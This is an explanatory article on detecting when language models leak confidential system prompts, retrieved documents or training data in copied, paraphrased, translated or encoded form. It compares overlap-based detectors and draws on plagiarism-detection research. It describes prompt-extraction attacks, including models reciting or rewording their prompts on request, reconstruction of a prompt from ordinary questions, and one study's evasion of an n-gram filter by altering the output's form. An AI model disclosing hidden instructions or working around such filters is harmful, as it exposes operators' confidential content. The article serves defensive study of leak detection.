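# Detecting paraphrased leakage of confidential model instructions and data

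## What is a leak when the wording changes?

Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs) usually give the model text that customers are not supposed to read. A shop's support chatbot may have two pages of instructions from the shop, and an office assistant may search internal files before it answers. The model needs this text to do its work but sometimes reveals it. Leak detection is the attempt to notice when that happens, most often by comparing the model's output with the private text.

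The simplest way to detect a leak is to look for words shared by the output and the confidential text. This works well on copies, but a model can also disclose the same content in a paraphrase, a translation or a one-line summary, which may share few words with the original. Whether such an output counts as a leak, and how serious it is, depends on what the owner was trying to protect.

### Where the confidential text comes from

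An LLM application typically gives the model much more text than the user sees. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists system instructions, the conversation so far, the user's message, retrieved content, and the output of tools (programs that the model can call), which together make up the model's context. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI and developer messages come from whoever built the application. Users typically see only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that the system and developer messages exist. Both kinds of hidden message are commonly called the "system prompt", meaning the instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. Because the system prompt is in the same context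 as the user's question, the model can copy from it as easily as from anything the user typed.

The application adds retrieved context later, during the conversation, by searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Some disclosure is intended, since the model is supposed to answer from the passages. A leak occurs when an answer contains something that this particular user has no right to know.

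Training data, the text a model learned from, is not in the context, but models can sometimes reproduce stretches of it from memory. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss got Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about the model's own values. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that the document was not part of the system prompt and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed it came from training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the full text, more than 35,000 tokens (word pieces) long, as *Claude's Constitution*. A detector that checked only for leaks of the system prompt would have had nothing to match those outputs against. A detector can catch leaks only of the text it is set up to protect, which may be a system prompt, a set of retrieved documents or training data.

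Owners have commercial reasons to keep system prompts secret. Jiang, Jin and He (2024) note in *PromptKeeper* that these prompts often contain business logic, and that a prompt can be worth more to a firm than the model, which competitors can also use. Prompts may also contain safety rules, which are easier to evade for someone who knows them.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, thinks much of this secrecy is misplaced. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret and to keep passwords and similar data out of it. The successor list, which OWASP (2026) published in August, widens the category to "hidden context exposure". SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the category includes developer instructions, policy information and tool descriptions,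 and that OWASP still advises developers to assume people can discover all of it.

This is plainly right for passwords. It helps less with retrieved documents, because the model has to read them to answer. SecureFlag, a security firm, also counts these documents as hidden context in its guide to the new category, *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*. Telling the model not to disclose hidden context doesn't help much either. In *I've Decided to Leak*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added a sentence forbidding disclosure to the system prompts of a small 2024 model, and its leak rate barely changed. OWASP prefers to have an independent system inspect the output, which is what a leak detector does.

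### From an exact copy to a good guess

Suppose a shop's system prompt contains this instruction: "Never offer refunds above 40 euros without approval from the duty manager." The table lists several ways a customer could learn of it, roughly in order of distance from the source.

| Kind of leak | What the customer might receive | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The sentence itself | Wording, order, facts and gist |
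| Near-verbatim | "I must never offer refunds above 40 euros without the duty manager's approval." | Most of the wording and order, all the facts |
| Paraphrase | "If you want more than €40 back, whoever is in charge of the shift has to agree first." | The facts and the gist |
| Translation | "Ne proposez jamais de remboursement supérieur à 40 euros sans l'accord du responsable de service." | The facts, the gist and much of the order, but hardly a word |
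| Summary | "Larger refunds need a manager's approval." | The gist, without the figure |
| Encoding | The sentence as a string of character codes | Everything, once someone decodes it |
| Inference | No statement at all: a 35-euro refund comes through at once, a 45-euro refund goes to a manager | An estimate of the facts |

The ordering is approximate. A translation replaces nearly every word but keeps every fact, while a summary in the original language may reuse several words and still omit the one number that mattered. Encoding fits the scale worst because the output looks nothing like the source but contains all of it.

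The boundaries between these kinds are also unclear in real outputs. Dong and colleagues print a series of responses in which it is hard to say where copying stops and paraphrase begins. All of them answer requests for a single system prompt, which asks the model to play a "gnomist" who suggests activities and hobbies. One response is an exact copy. Another adds a short preface and changes a British spelling to an American one. Further along, "you will provide me" becomes "my role is to provide you", and then whole clauses change places. In one response the model declines to repeat its system prompt but then offers unique ideas for hobbies, yard design and creative indoor activities, which is most of what the prompt contained.

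Inference differs from other kinds of leak because no single output need disclose anything. Jiang and colleagues describe attacks that ask only ordinary customer questions about what an assistant does and reconstruct the prompt from the answers. They also point out that no defence can rule this out entirely, because perfect privacy for a system prompt would mean not giving it to the model. Once the model follows an instruction, someone who watches its behaviour can learn something about that instruction, so the operator can only choose how much to reveal.

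Dong and colleagues define a leak by two conditions. The model must follow the attacker's request instead of its system prompt, and its behaviour must reveal the main contents of that prompt. A verbatim copy is sufficient but not necessary, since a model can also reveal the main contents by translating, encoding or rephrasing them. Their reason is that disclosure in any format may be unacceptable when an operator has put confidential information in the prompt.

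This is a clear improvement on counting copies, but both conditions leave gaps. "Main contents" fits an attacker who wants the whole prompt. If a reply reveals only the 40-euro limit from a two-page prompt, the main contents have not leaked, even though the limit may be the only line the shop cared about. Nayan and colleagues allow for this by including partial recovery of the prompt in the attacker's aim. The first condition, which requires the model to follow an attack, misses a customer who works out the limit from ordinary refunds. The definition also takes judgement to apply. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 500 responses as leaks or not, disagreed on 36 (about 7%), and settled those by discussion. If the people writing the definition disagree this often, no automatic detector can be expected to match human labels perfectly.

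### Secrecy of wording and secrecy of facts

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing two things an owner might want to protect. One is the text as a piece of work. Dong and colleagues mention a thriving market in prompts, and someone who sells prompts loses a product when a buyer gets the full text for free. A vague summary does the seller little harm. A close paraphrase is a harder case, because it may work about as well as the original when given to another model.

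The other is what the text says. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan amount of $10,000. A customer who learns those figures has learned everything worth hiding, however the chatbot phrases them. In the refund example, a reply of "forty euros" to a question about the limit discloses it completely, although one of those two words does not appear in that form in the instruction.

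Conversely, if the shop prints its refund limit on its website, a reply that repeats the instruction word for word confirms how the prompt is phrased but discloses no confidential fact. Shared wording is evidence that a model drew on a text, but judging whether any harm followed requires knowing what is already public and what this user is allowed to see.

Facts about the application's behaviour are also harder to keep secret than the wording of its instructions. OWASP considers it almost certain that attackers can work out many of the rules and formatting restrictions by using the application, even if they never see the exact text. An operator can reasonably hope to stop a chatbot from reciting its instructions, but not to prevent users from ever noticing when refunds go to a manager.

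### Blocking leaks and counting them

Detectors do two jobs, and a method that suits one can fail at the other. In a live service, the detector has to act before the user reads the reply, so it must be fast, and it must also use little compute. A missed leak harms the owner, and a false alarm spoils an answer for an innocent user. Jiang and colleagues built a live detector that checks each reply and, if the reply seems to depend too heavily on the secret prompt, has the model write a new one from a harmless substitute prompt.

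Researchers count successful leaks after the attacks to measure how vulnerable a model is or how well a defence works. They can take their time, and they have the protected text, the attacker's request and the complete reply, but the number of responses makes labelling by hand difficult. Dong and colleagues collected 596,992 responses and estimated that labelling them by hand would take about 3,582 hours. They instead used software that combined a score for shared wording with an LLM judge, a language model asked to decide whether an output discloses the protected text.

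Nayan and colleagues separate detecting extraction attempts from measuring leaks. Their live detector processes only the users' queries, not the replies or the protected prompt, so it can recognise behaviour associated with extraction but cannot determine whether a leak has occurred. The evaluators examine the replies after the experiment to measure how much leaked.

Counting mistakes are easy to overlook because nobody complains about them. If researchers count leaks only by shared words, a defence that turns copies into paraphrases will appear to work, and so will a detector that misses those paraphrases. A low published leak rate therefore means little unless readers know how the researchers defined a leak.

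### Scoring a detector

Most detectors score each output and flag any that scores at or above a threshold the operator picks. Suppose a detector scores ten outputs. The five real leaks score 0.95, 0.80, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20, and the five harmless outputs score 0.60, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Recall is the share of real leaks that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real leaks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags.

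| Threshold | Leaks flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 80% | 67% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more leaks but also raises more false alarms. If the score measures shared wording, the two highest-scoring leaks are probably copies, and the one scoring 0.20 might be a translation. A detector can therefore have perfect precision, as in the first row, and still miss most of the reworded leaks.

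AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen leak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless output. The ten outputs form 25 pairs of one leak and one harmless output, and the leak scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but an operator has to run the detector at a specific threshold, on traffic where far fewer than half of the outputs are leaks. If one output in a thousand were a leak, the middle row's false positive rate would mean about 200 false alarms for each leak, whether or not the detector caught it.

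The meaning of "false positive" varies between papers. Jiang and colleagues use it for cases where their test reports no leakage although there is some, which most other researchers would call a false negative.

### The parallel with plagiarism

Plagiarism software has a similar task. It compares a suspicious text with a source and looks for signs that one came from the other, and it has had to deal for years with people who reword what they copy. A chatbot operator's job is easier in one respect, because the operator already has the protected text, while plagiarism software may have to search an enormous collection for the source.

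In other respects, the operator's job is harder than detecting plagiarism. A student can make copying legitimate by citing the source, but a chatbot that says it is quoting its system prompt has still leaked it. A chatbot will also echo its instructions when it follows them correctly, for instance by telling a customer that the duty manager has to approve a refund. And plagiarism software usually has at least a passage to compare, while the refund limit is only two words long.

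## How do overlap-based detectors work?

An overlap-based detector scores how many words or characters a model's output shares with the protected text. Methods differ in the unit they compare, whether the shared pieces have to be adjacent, and what they divide the count by. The divisor matters a great deal for leaks. All of the methods are simple enough to work through by hand on the shop's twelve-word refund instruction, "Never offer refunds above 40 euros without approval from the duty manager".

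Nearly every method first normalizes both texts by converting capitals to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that formatting changes cannot hide a copy.

### Exact search and the five-word filter

The simplest check searches the output for an exact copy of the protected text. Searching for a whole system prompt at once often fails, because models often add a preface or turn paragraphs into a numbered list. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) therefore searched for each sentence separately. Their exact-match test counts a prompt as leaked only if every sentence appears unchanged in the attacker's reconstruction. The test misses a leak if a single capital or space is altered, or if one sentence out of twenty is missing.

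A filter on five-word runs (5-grams) can catch a reply that copies only part of an instruction. The refund instruction contains eight such runs, from "never offer refunds above 40" to "approval from the duty manager". The software stores these runs and checks every five-word run in each reply against them. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, a single match is enough for the filter to replace the whole reply with an empty string.

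Since any match counts, this filter catches one copied sentence however long the rest of the prompt is, but it can easily miss a light edit. For example, the edited sentence "Never offer refunds above forty euros without approval from your duty manager" keeps ten of the original's twelve words but shares no run of five words with it.

Stock phrases cause false alarms. If a system prompt opens with "You are a helpful assistant", that five-word run goes on the list, and a customer who wants help writing a chatbot prompt may get an empty reply. Shorter runs catch more leaks but also cause more false alarms. A three-word filter would catch "Refunds over 40 euros need the duty manager to sign off first" because it contains "the duty manager", but it would also block every harmless reply containing that phrase.

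### Counting shared n-grams

A detector can also count how many of the n-grams match and report a proportion. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, gave the two standard formulas. For a protected text P and an output O:

containment of P in O = (distinct n-grams that occur in both) ÷ (distinct n-grams in P)

resemblance of P and O = (distinct n-grams that occur in both) ÷ (distinct n-grams in either)

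Broder used resemblance to find near-duplicates among more than 30 million web pages. At a threshold of 50%, 12.3 million of them fell into 3.6 million clusters. Containment suits leak detection better. If a chatbot prints its whole system prompt and then a long story, the resemblance is low because the story adds many other n-grams, but the containment is still 1.

Long n-grams make either score sensitive to small edits, because each word belongs to as many as n of them. Replacing "above" with "over" in the refund instruction destroys four of its eight five-word runs, which cuts the containment from 1.0 to 0.5. With single words the containment would be 11/12, but single words don't capture order, so any text with the same vocabulary would score well.

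garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, uses containment with runs of four characters. Its detector reports the proportion of the system prompt's character 4-grams that occur in the output, ignoring case by default. Short character runs tolerate changes of word ending: "manager" and "manager's" share "mana", "anag", "nage" and "ager". According to the documentation, 1.0 means an exact match, about 0.85 means minor differences in wording, and about 0.5 means some shared phrases among a good deal of unrelated content.

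garak has a special rule for truncated copies. If a model reaches its length limit after reciting half of a prompt, plain containment would be about 0.5, but garak assigns a default score of 0.95 when the entire output is a verbatim piece of the prompt. The rule doesn't apply if the model adds a preface, because the output then includes text from outside the prompt. garak also has a stricter variant that flags only close matches, and both variants have a default minimum prompt length of 20.

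Garak's *sysprompt extraction* probe draws system prompts (50 by default) from two collections, gives them to the model under test and then tries to extract them. Because garak supplies the prompts, the detector always has the right text to compare against. This makes the probe suitable for measuring a model before release, but an operator would need a separate check on live replies.

### ROUGE-L recall and its relatives

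Researchers who count leaks often use ROUGE-L recall, from a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading automatic summaries. It relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between:

ROUGE-L recall = (length of the LCS of P and O) ÷ (number of words in P)

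Zhang and colleagues treat this score as the fraction of the prompt that has leaked, and count a prompt as extracted when the score is at least 90%. Even for near-copies, the choice of test affects how many prompts count as extracted. For Llama-2-chat-7B, a small 2023 model, they counted 44.6% of prompts as extracted using exact match and 87.0% using the 90% threshold.

To find the LCS, software compares the two texts from the beginning, one word at a time. Write L(i, j) for the length of the LCS of the first i words of the protected text and the first j words of the output. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization* sets out the standard rule:

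- If i or j is zero, L(i, j) = 0.
- If word i of the protected text equals word j of the output, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.
- Otherwise, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

The program fills in a grid, and the answer is in the bottom right corner. Here is the grid for "refunds above 40 euros" (down the side) and "refunds over 40 euros" (across the top):

| | refunds | over | 40 | euros |
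|---|---|---|---|---|
| **refunds** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **above** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **40** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **euros** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The LCS is "refunds 40 euros", which has three of the four words, so the recall is 0.75. Comparing a 600-word prompt with a 300-word reply takes a grid of 180,000 cells, which a computer can fill with very little work.

Because the longest common subsequence (LCS) allows gaps, replacing one word with a synonym removes only that word from the match, whereas it removed half of the five-word runs. However, extra words in the output can never lower the score. A very long answer will contain "the", "from" and "without" in the right order by chance, which raises its recall even though it has copied nothing. The LCS is also too sensitive to order. "Without approval from the duty manager, never offer refunds above 40 euros" contains every word of the instruction,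 but the LCS can include only one of the two halves, so the recall is 0.5.

BLEU, an older score from machine translation, instead measures the proportion of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference text. It is the geometric mean of the proportions for runs of one, two, three and four words, multiplied by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. In its basic form, BLEU is zero whenever the texts share no four-word run, because one of the four proportions is then zero. Padding also lowers the score, because a full copy of the prompt inside a long answer makes up only a small part of the answer's n-grams.

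### Fuzzy string matching

Fuzzy matching usually works on characters. It was designed for jobs such as finding a customer whose name has a typing error in it, and several libraries provide it ready-made. The basic score in RapidFuzz, a Python library, depends on how many single-character insertions and deletions would turn one string into the other. That is the same as an LCS calculation on characters:

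ratio = 100 × 2 × (length of the character LCS) ÷ (combined length of the two strings)

RapidFuzz's documentation compares "this is a test" with "this is a test!". The strings have 14 and 15 characters and share 14, so the ratio is 100 × 28/29, or 96.55.

One of the library's several variants, partial_ratio, slides the shorter string along the longer one and reports the score of the best match, so a copy inside a long answer still scores 100. A harmless short answer can also score 100. For example, "the duty manager" does so against the refund instruction because the instruction contains those exact words. Another variant, token_sort_ratio, sorts the words alphabetically before comparing them, so the swapped halves no longer lower the score.

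Guardrails AI's *Detect System Prompt Leakage* (2026) is a ready-made check for model output. It uses RapidFuzz to score each reply's similarity to the system prompt and reports a leak if the score is above a threshold, which is 40 out of 100 by default. In the documented example, the system prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." The reply "Here is some safe output." passes, and "I am a helpful assistant." fails.

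The documentation names the library but not which of its scores the check uses. If the check uses the basic ratio, the failing reply scores 86.8 and the passing one 37.7. The passing score is close to the threshold of 40 even though the two sentences compared are unrelated. English sentences of similar length share many letters in the same order by chance, so this threshold leaves little margin against false alarms.

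On long prompts, the same threshold would be too high. If a reply exactly copies a fraction f of the prompt, its basic ratio is 100 × 2f/(1 + f), which reaches 40 only when f is a quarter. A chatbot could therefore recite a fifth of its system prompt word for word and still pass. The ratio would also fall below 40 if the chatbot copied the whole prompt into an answer more than four times as long. Developers can change the threshold, and they probably also want to change the default response to a failed check from "noop" (no operation) to an alternative such as asking the model for a new answer or raising an error.

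### Fingerprints for large collections

An operator with one system prompt can compare it directly with every reply. Direct comparison is too slow for plagiarism software or for an office assistant that searches a million internal documents. Both can use document fingerprinting, which stores a small sample of each document's n-grams in an index.

The software first uses a hash function to turn every run of k characters into a number. Identical runs always get the same number, and different runs almost never do if the numbers are long enough. A "rolling" hash makes this faster. To move one character along, the software removes the contribution of the character that drops out and adds that of the new one, instead of recomputing the whole hash. It then has to choose which hashes to keep. Keeping every tenth one fails because inserting a single character at the start of a document shifts all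 the positions, so the copy no longer matches.

A better rule is to keep the hashes that are divisible by some number p, since that choice depends only on the text. But nothing limits the distance between two kept hashes, and a copied passage that falls in such a gap goes undetected. With p = 50, *Winnowing* found a gap of more than 29,900 characters in real web pages.

Their own method, winnowing, removes the gaps. It slides a window over w consecutive hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each. They illustrate it with the line "A do run run run, a do run run", which becomes "adorunrunrunadorunrun" after normalization. With k = 5 there are 17 hashes, for which they use made-up values that begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98 and 50.

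The first window of four numbers is 77, 74, 42 and 17, and the software keeps the smallest, 17. That same 17 is also the smallest number in the next two windows, so they add nothing. After all 14 windows, the software has kept five fingerprints: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

Winnowing guarantees a match whenever two documents share at least w + k − 1 consecutive characters (eight in the example). A shared stretch of that length contains a full window of hashes. The software chooses which hash to keep based only on the window's contents, so it keeps the same one in both documents. It never matches anything shorter than k characters, which keeps out common words.

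The index stays small because neighbouring windows usually have the same minimum. Two adjacent windows together cover w + 1 hashes, and the second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is first or last, which has probability 2/(w + 1) for random hashes. In a test on 500,000 web pages with k = 50 and w = 100, Schleimer and colleagues kept 38.5 million of 1.94 billion hashes, almost exactly the predicted 2%.

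Those settings suit web pages but would be a poor choice for a chatbot, because they guarantee detection only for copied passages of at least 149 characters. The refund instruction has 62 characters without spaces, so even a perfect copy could go undetected. An operator who wants to catch single sentences needs smaller values, which make the index larger. The same trade-off applies, at a far larger scale, to filters that check outputs against a whole training set.

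### What overlap is good at

On copies, these methods work very well. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the five-word filter cut the success rate of their basic attack to 0% on all three models for which they report it, including GPT-4, because that attack relied on the model reciting its prompt. (They then got past the filter by having models alter the form of the output.)

False matches are rare when the runs are long, since two people seldom write the same 50 characters independently. In a sample of 20,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that 82% of the fingerprints occurred only once, and that the most common strings included menu text such as lists of languages. They also report that in years of experience with MOSS, a widely used service that checks programming homework for plagiarism by fingerprinting, false positives "appear to be non-existent". A false positive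 here means that the text doesn't really match. A real match may still be unimportant, for example if the text is a refund rule that is already on the shop's website.

Overlap methods also need little compute and no second language model, so they can run on every reply before the user sees it. When they flag a reply, they can show the matching words, so a developer can tell in a few seconds whether the flag was justified.

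### Five replies to one instruction

Suppose the shop wants to keep the 40-euro limit secret but doesn't mind customers knowing that a manager is involved. The table shows how five possible replies score against the refund instruction. The last column uses garak's definition, the share of the instruction's 70 character-level 4-grams that occur in the reply, counting spaces but not final punctuation.

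| Reply | Discloses the limit? | Longest shared run | ROUGE-L recall | Character 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim: "Never offer refunds above 40 euros without approval from the duty manager" | Yes | 12 words | 12/12 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase: "Refunds over 40 euros need the duty manager to sign off first" | Yes | 3 words | 6/12 = 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Translation: "Tout remboursement de plus de 40 euros doit être approuvé par le responsable de service" | Yes | 2 words | 2/12 = 0.17 | 0.17 |
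| Summary: "Large refunds need a manager's approval" | No | 1 word | 2/12 = 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Refusal: "I cannot offer refunds without approval from the manager" | No | 4 words | 7/12 = 0.58 | 0.60 |

The five-word filter blocks the verbatim copy and lets the other four through, so it raises no false alarms but misses two of the three disclosures.

No threshold on ROUGE-L recall catches more of the leaks without also flagging a harmless reply. To catch the paraphrase, an operator has to set the threshold at 0.50 or lower, which also flags the refusal, the reply a well-behaved chatbot would give. To catch the translation, the threshold has to be 0.17 or lower, which flags all five replies. The translation has the same score as the summary, even though only the translation gives away the figure. Over the six pairs of a disclosing and a non-disclosing reply, with ties counted as half, the AUROC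 is 0.58. For character 4-grams it is 0.5, the same as guessing. Five invented replies can't show how often this happens with real outputs, but they do show that the score measures something other than harm.

Dividing the LCS by the length of the reply instead doesn't fix the ranking, because the refusal still scores 0.78 and the paraphrase 0.50. BLEU gives both lower scores. The refusal gets about 0.26, and the paraphrase gets zero because it shares no run of four words.

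### Why short leaks score low, and what survives rewording

The length of the reply limits ROUGE-L recall, whatever the wording. The longest common subsequence cannot be longer than the reply, so recall cannexceed the length of the reply divided by the length of the protected text. A summary one tenth as long as the prompt can score at most 0.1, even if every word in it comes from the prompt and it includes everything the owner cared about. Similarly, if the refund instruction takes up 12 words of a 600-word system prompt, a reply that repeats only that instruction exactly scores 12/600, or 0.02. With a 90% threshold, the detector can flag a reply only if it is at least 90% as long as the prompt.

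An operator can avoid this ceiling by scoring each sentence of the prompt separately and taking the highest result. The verbatim copy then scores 1.0 again, but the refusal also returns to 0.58, and a very short instruction such as "Be polite" will match many harmless replies. Sentence-by-sentence scoring helps detect partial copies but does little to detect paraphrases.

Some parts of a text, such as people's names, product codes, web addresses, prices and lines of program code, tend to survive any rewording because they have no synonyms. In the French reply, the only words left from the original are "40" and "euros", which are also the two that matter. A translator leaves such parts unchanged, and a summary that omits them often omits the secret too.

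This suggests searching for such items directly. An internal project name or a password almost never turns up in a reply by accident, so one exact match is good evidence of a leak, whatever language surrounds it. Ordinary numbers are harder to search for, because "40" will also appear in opening hours, shoe sizes and delivery times. A detector would have to require a word like "refund" nearby, in every language the chatbot can reply in, and recognize "forty" and "€40" as the same amount. Someone also has to list the sensitive items in advance, which is feasible for a two-page system prompt but much less so for a million retrieved documents.

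## What has plagiarism research found about disguised copying?

Since 2009, plagiarism researchers have used thousands of test cases to measure how often disguised copies get past detectors. They call any change that hides the source of copied text "obfuscation", and they have found that its effect depends heavily on the detector. In one standard test, a detector that looks only for eight identical words in a row missed nearly 90% of the reworded text. Other detectors, some of which also did little more than count shared words, found most of the scrambled and back-translated text in the same test, but all the detectors performed poorly on summaries.

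### Changing the words or fooling the software

*A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (Abdelhamid, Batata and Azouaou, 2022) describes a classification by Foltýnek, Meuschke and Gipp that sorts copies by how much of the original survives. This matters more for detection than the copier's motive or way of citing the source, which some other classifications use. A plain copy keeps the characters. Swapping in synonyms keeps the sentence structure, a paraphrase or translation keeps only the meaning, and the most thorough disguise keeps only the ideas or the structure of the argument. The leaks of the refund instruction follow roughly the same order. The classification also includes ghostwriting, which comparing texts can't reveal because the ghostwriter hasn't copied anything.

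Abdelhamid and colleagues use the term "content obfuscation" for changes to the text itself. They distinguish these from technical exploits, which change what the software reads but not what a reader sees, for example by using characters that look normal but have different codes. They tried several exploits on eight plagiarism detection systems, and some reported 0% similarity for copied text. One system, Oxsico, detected the odd characters in English and French, changed them back and continued its analysis.

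A chatbot operator can do the same by converting every reply to a standard set of characters before comparing it with the protected text. Like ignoring capitals, this normalization easily handles many character tricks, but it doesn't help detect paraphrases. A test that mixes these tricks with paraphrases is therefore hard to interpret, because a detector can fail half of it due to a problem that a developer could fix quickly.

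### How the PAN contests built their test cases

Most of the evidence on disguised copying comes from PAN, a series of contests in which research teams run their detectors on the same data. The organizers started it because there was no standard way to tell which method performed best (Barrón-Cedeño and Rosso, *Towards the 2nd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection and Beyond*). The contest ran every year from 2009 to 2015. In 2015 it also covered the test collections themselves, and Zarrabi, Rafiei and colleagues examined five that teams had submitted (*Evaluation of Text Reuse Corpora for Text Alignment Task of plagiarism Detection*, 2015).

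From 2012 the organizers split the problem into two tasks. In "source retrieval", a detector uses a search engine to find the sources of a suspicious document. In "text alignment", it receives a suspicious document and a possible source, and marks the passages that match. Text alignment is much closer to the job of a chatbot operator, who already has the protected text.

Potthast, Hagen and colleagues (2013), in *Overview of the 5th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*, describe the collection that later researchers used most. It has 10,000 pairs of documents. One group of 2,000 pairs contains no plagiarism, and the other four groups differ in what happened to the copied passages:

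- **No obfuscation.** The passage is a plain copy.
- **Random obfuscation.** Software shuffled, added, deleted and replaced words, which left text that nobody could read.
- **Cyclic translation.** Translation services turned an English passage into one to three other languages in turn and then back into English. The organizers used three different services for each passage, because one service alone gave back almost the same text.
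- **Summary.** The organizers took news articles that people had already summarized in about 100 words, and planted the summaries in other news articles.

The summary group also has a control for shared names. A summary usually keeps the names of people and places, so a detector could do well by matching names alone. The organizers therefore made 1,896 decoys, which contain names from the source article but no summary of it, compared with 474 documents that contain a real summary.

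Unlike these four groups, the 2012 collection includes paraphrases that people wrote by hand. For source retrieval, the organizers also had 27 writers produce 297 long essays from web sources. They told the writers to change the borrowed text as much as they thought necessary to avoid automatic detection. Some writers made only superficial changes, while others reworded heavily and combined passages from several sources.

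Kraus (2016), in the survey *Plagiarism Detection*, reports two complaints about the PAN collections. They contained too little human paraphrasing relative to artificial paraphrasing, and they put copied passages into documents on unrelated subjects, which real plagiarists rarely do. Kraus also noticed that many teams entered the same method each year with adjusted settings, so some of the progress probably came from tuning methods to the test.

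### The plagdet score

PAN ranked detectors by a score called plagdet, which starts from precision and recall measured in characters. Recall here is the average share of each copied passage that the detector marks, and precision is the average share of each marked passage that really is copied. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The organizers also wanted to penalize detectors that report one copied passage as a scatter of fragments, which a teacher would find tiresome to review. They measured this as granularity, the average number of separate detections per copied passage, counting only the passages that the detector found at all. The full score is:

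plagdet = F1 ÷ log₂(1 + granularity)

With one detection per passage, the granularity is 1, the logarithm is also 1, and plagdet equals F1. With three detections per passage, the logarithm is 2, so plagdet is half of F1 even if the detector marked every copied character. On the 2013 collection, the organizers' simple baseline had a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.34, which gives an F1 of 0.50. Its granularity of 1.27 lowered its plagdet to 0.42.

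Parts of this score don't matter for leaks, because an operator needs only one alarm per reply, whether the software marks one passage or three. Counting characters also has the same weakness as ROUGE-L recall, because it gives the "40" in the refund instruction no more weight than any other two characters.

A year later, the organizers added a measure that suits leak detection better. *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014) also scored detectors by document pair. A pair counts as found if the detector covers more than half of at least one copied passage without marking too much else. The best detector that year had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.91 by this measure.

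### Results by type of obfuscation

The table shows recall on the 2013 collection, with precision in brackets. Except for the baseline and STEREO, each detector is named after the contestant who submitted it.

| Detector | Plain copy | Random | Cyclic translation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAN baseline | 1.00 (0.89) | 0.04 (0.98) | 0.09 (0.98) | 0.04 (0.91) |
| STEREO, 2021 | 0.90 (0.88) | 0.11 (0.90) | 0.16 (0.88) | 0.10 (0.99) |
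| Kong, 2012 | 0.95 (0.81) | 0.78 (0.89) | 0.85 (0.85) | 0.30 (0.96) |
| Suchomel, 2013 | 1.00 (0.69) | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.67 (0.68) | 0.56 (0.67) |
| Glinos, 2014 | 0.96 (0.96) | 0.72 (0.97) | 0.76 (0.96) | 0.49 (0.96) |
| Sanchez-Perez, 2014 | 0.98 (0.83) | 0.86 (0.91) | 0.89 (0.88) | 0.41 (1.00) |

In *A large dataset of scientific text reuse in Open-Access publications*, Gienapp, Kircheis and colleagues (2021) describe STEREO, a system they built to find reused passages in 4.2 million scientific papers. It looks for runs of eight words that occur in both documents and joins matches within 250 characters of each other. Its precision is about 0.9 or higher on every type of copy, but its recall drops from 0.90 to between 0.10 and 0.16 when someone has changed the wording.

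Gienapp and colleagues report an overall recall of 0.46, which overstates how much plagiarism was detected. The figure is close to the unweighted average of all five groups, including the pairs with no plagiarism, for which they enter a recall of 1.00. The average for the four groups that contain plagiarism is about 0.32.

Gienapp and colleagues deliberately accepted low recall because they wanted a clean dataset, so they chose settings that favoured precision. Even this fast method needed five and a half months on a cluster of 130 machines. They also expected most reuse in science to be nearly literal. STEREO therefore shows what matching long exact runs can do, and its recall doesn't represent the limit of the field.

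The detector by Sanchez-Perez and colleagues found 86% of the randomly obfuscated text and 89% of the back-translated text, without any model of what the sentences mean. It compares sentences instead of fixed runs of words. It lists the words in each sentence, gives rare words more weight than common ones, and matches two sentences if their weighted lists are similar enough by two different measures. Word order doesn't matter, and a sentence can lose several of its words and still match. The detector then joins neighbouring matches into passages. If the source passage is more than three times as long as the suspicious one, the detector treats the suspicious passage as a summary and switches to more permissive settings.

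Some other teams loosened the match by sorting the words within each run alphabetically, so that swapping two neighbouring words made no difference, and some allowed runs to skip a word. Several used runs of only very common words, such as "the" and "of", on the theory that a copier replaces the content words and leaves the common ones in place.

The contestants in 2014 had access to the test data beforehand. Potthast and colleagues say that no team mentions training on it, but that some of the improvement may come from this access. Kong's detector is better evidence because the team submitted it in 2012, before this collection was in use. It still found 78% of the randomly obfuscated text and 85% of the back-translated text. The large gain over matching exact runs is therefore real, even if the last few percentage points are doubtful.

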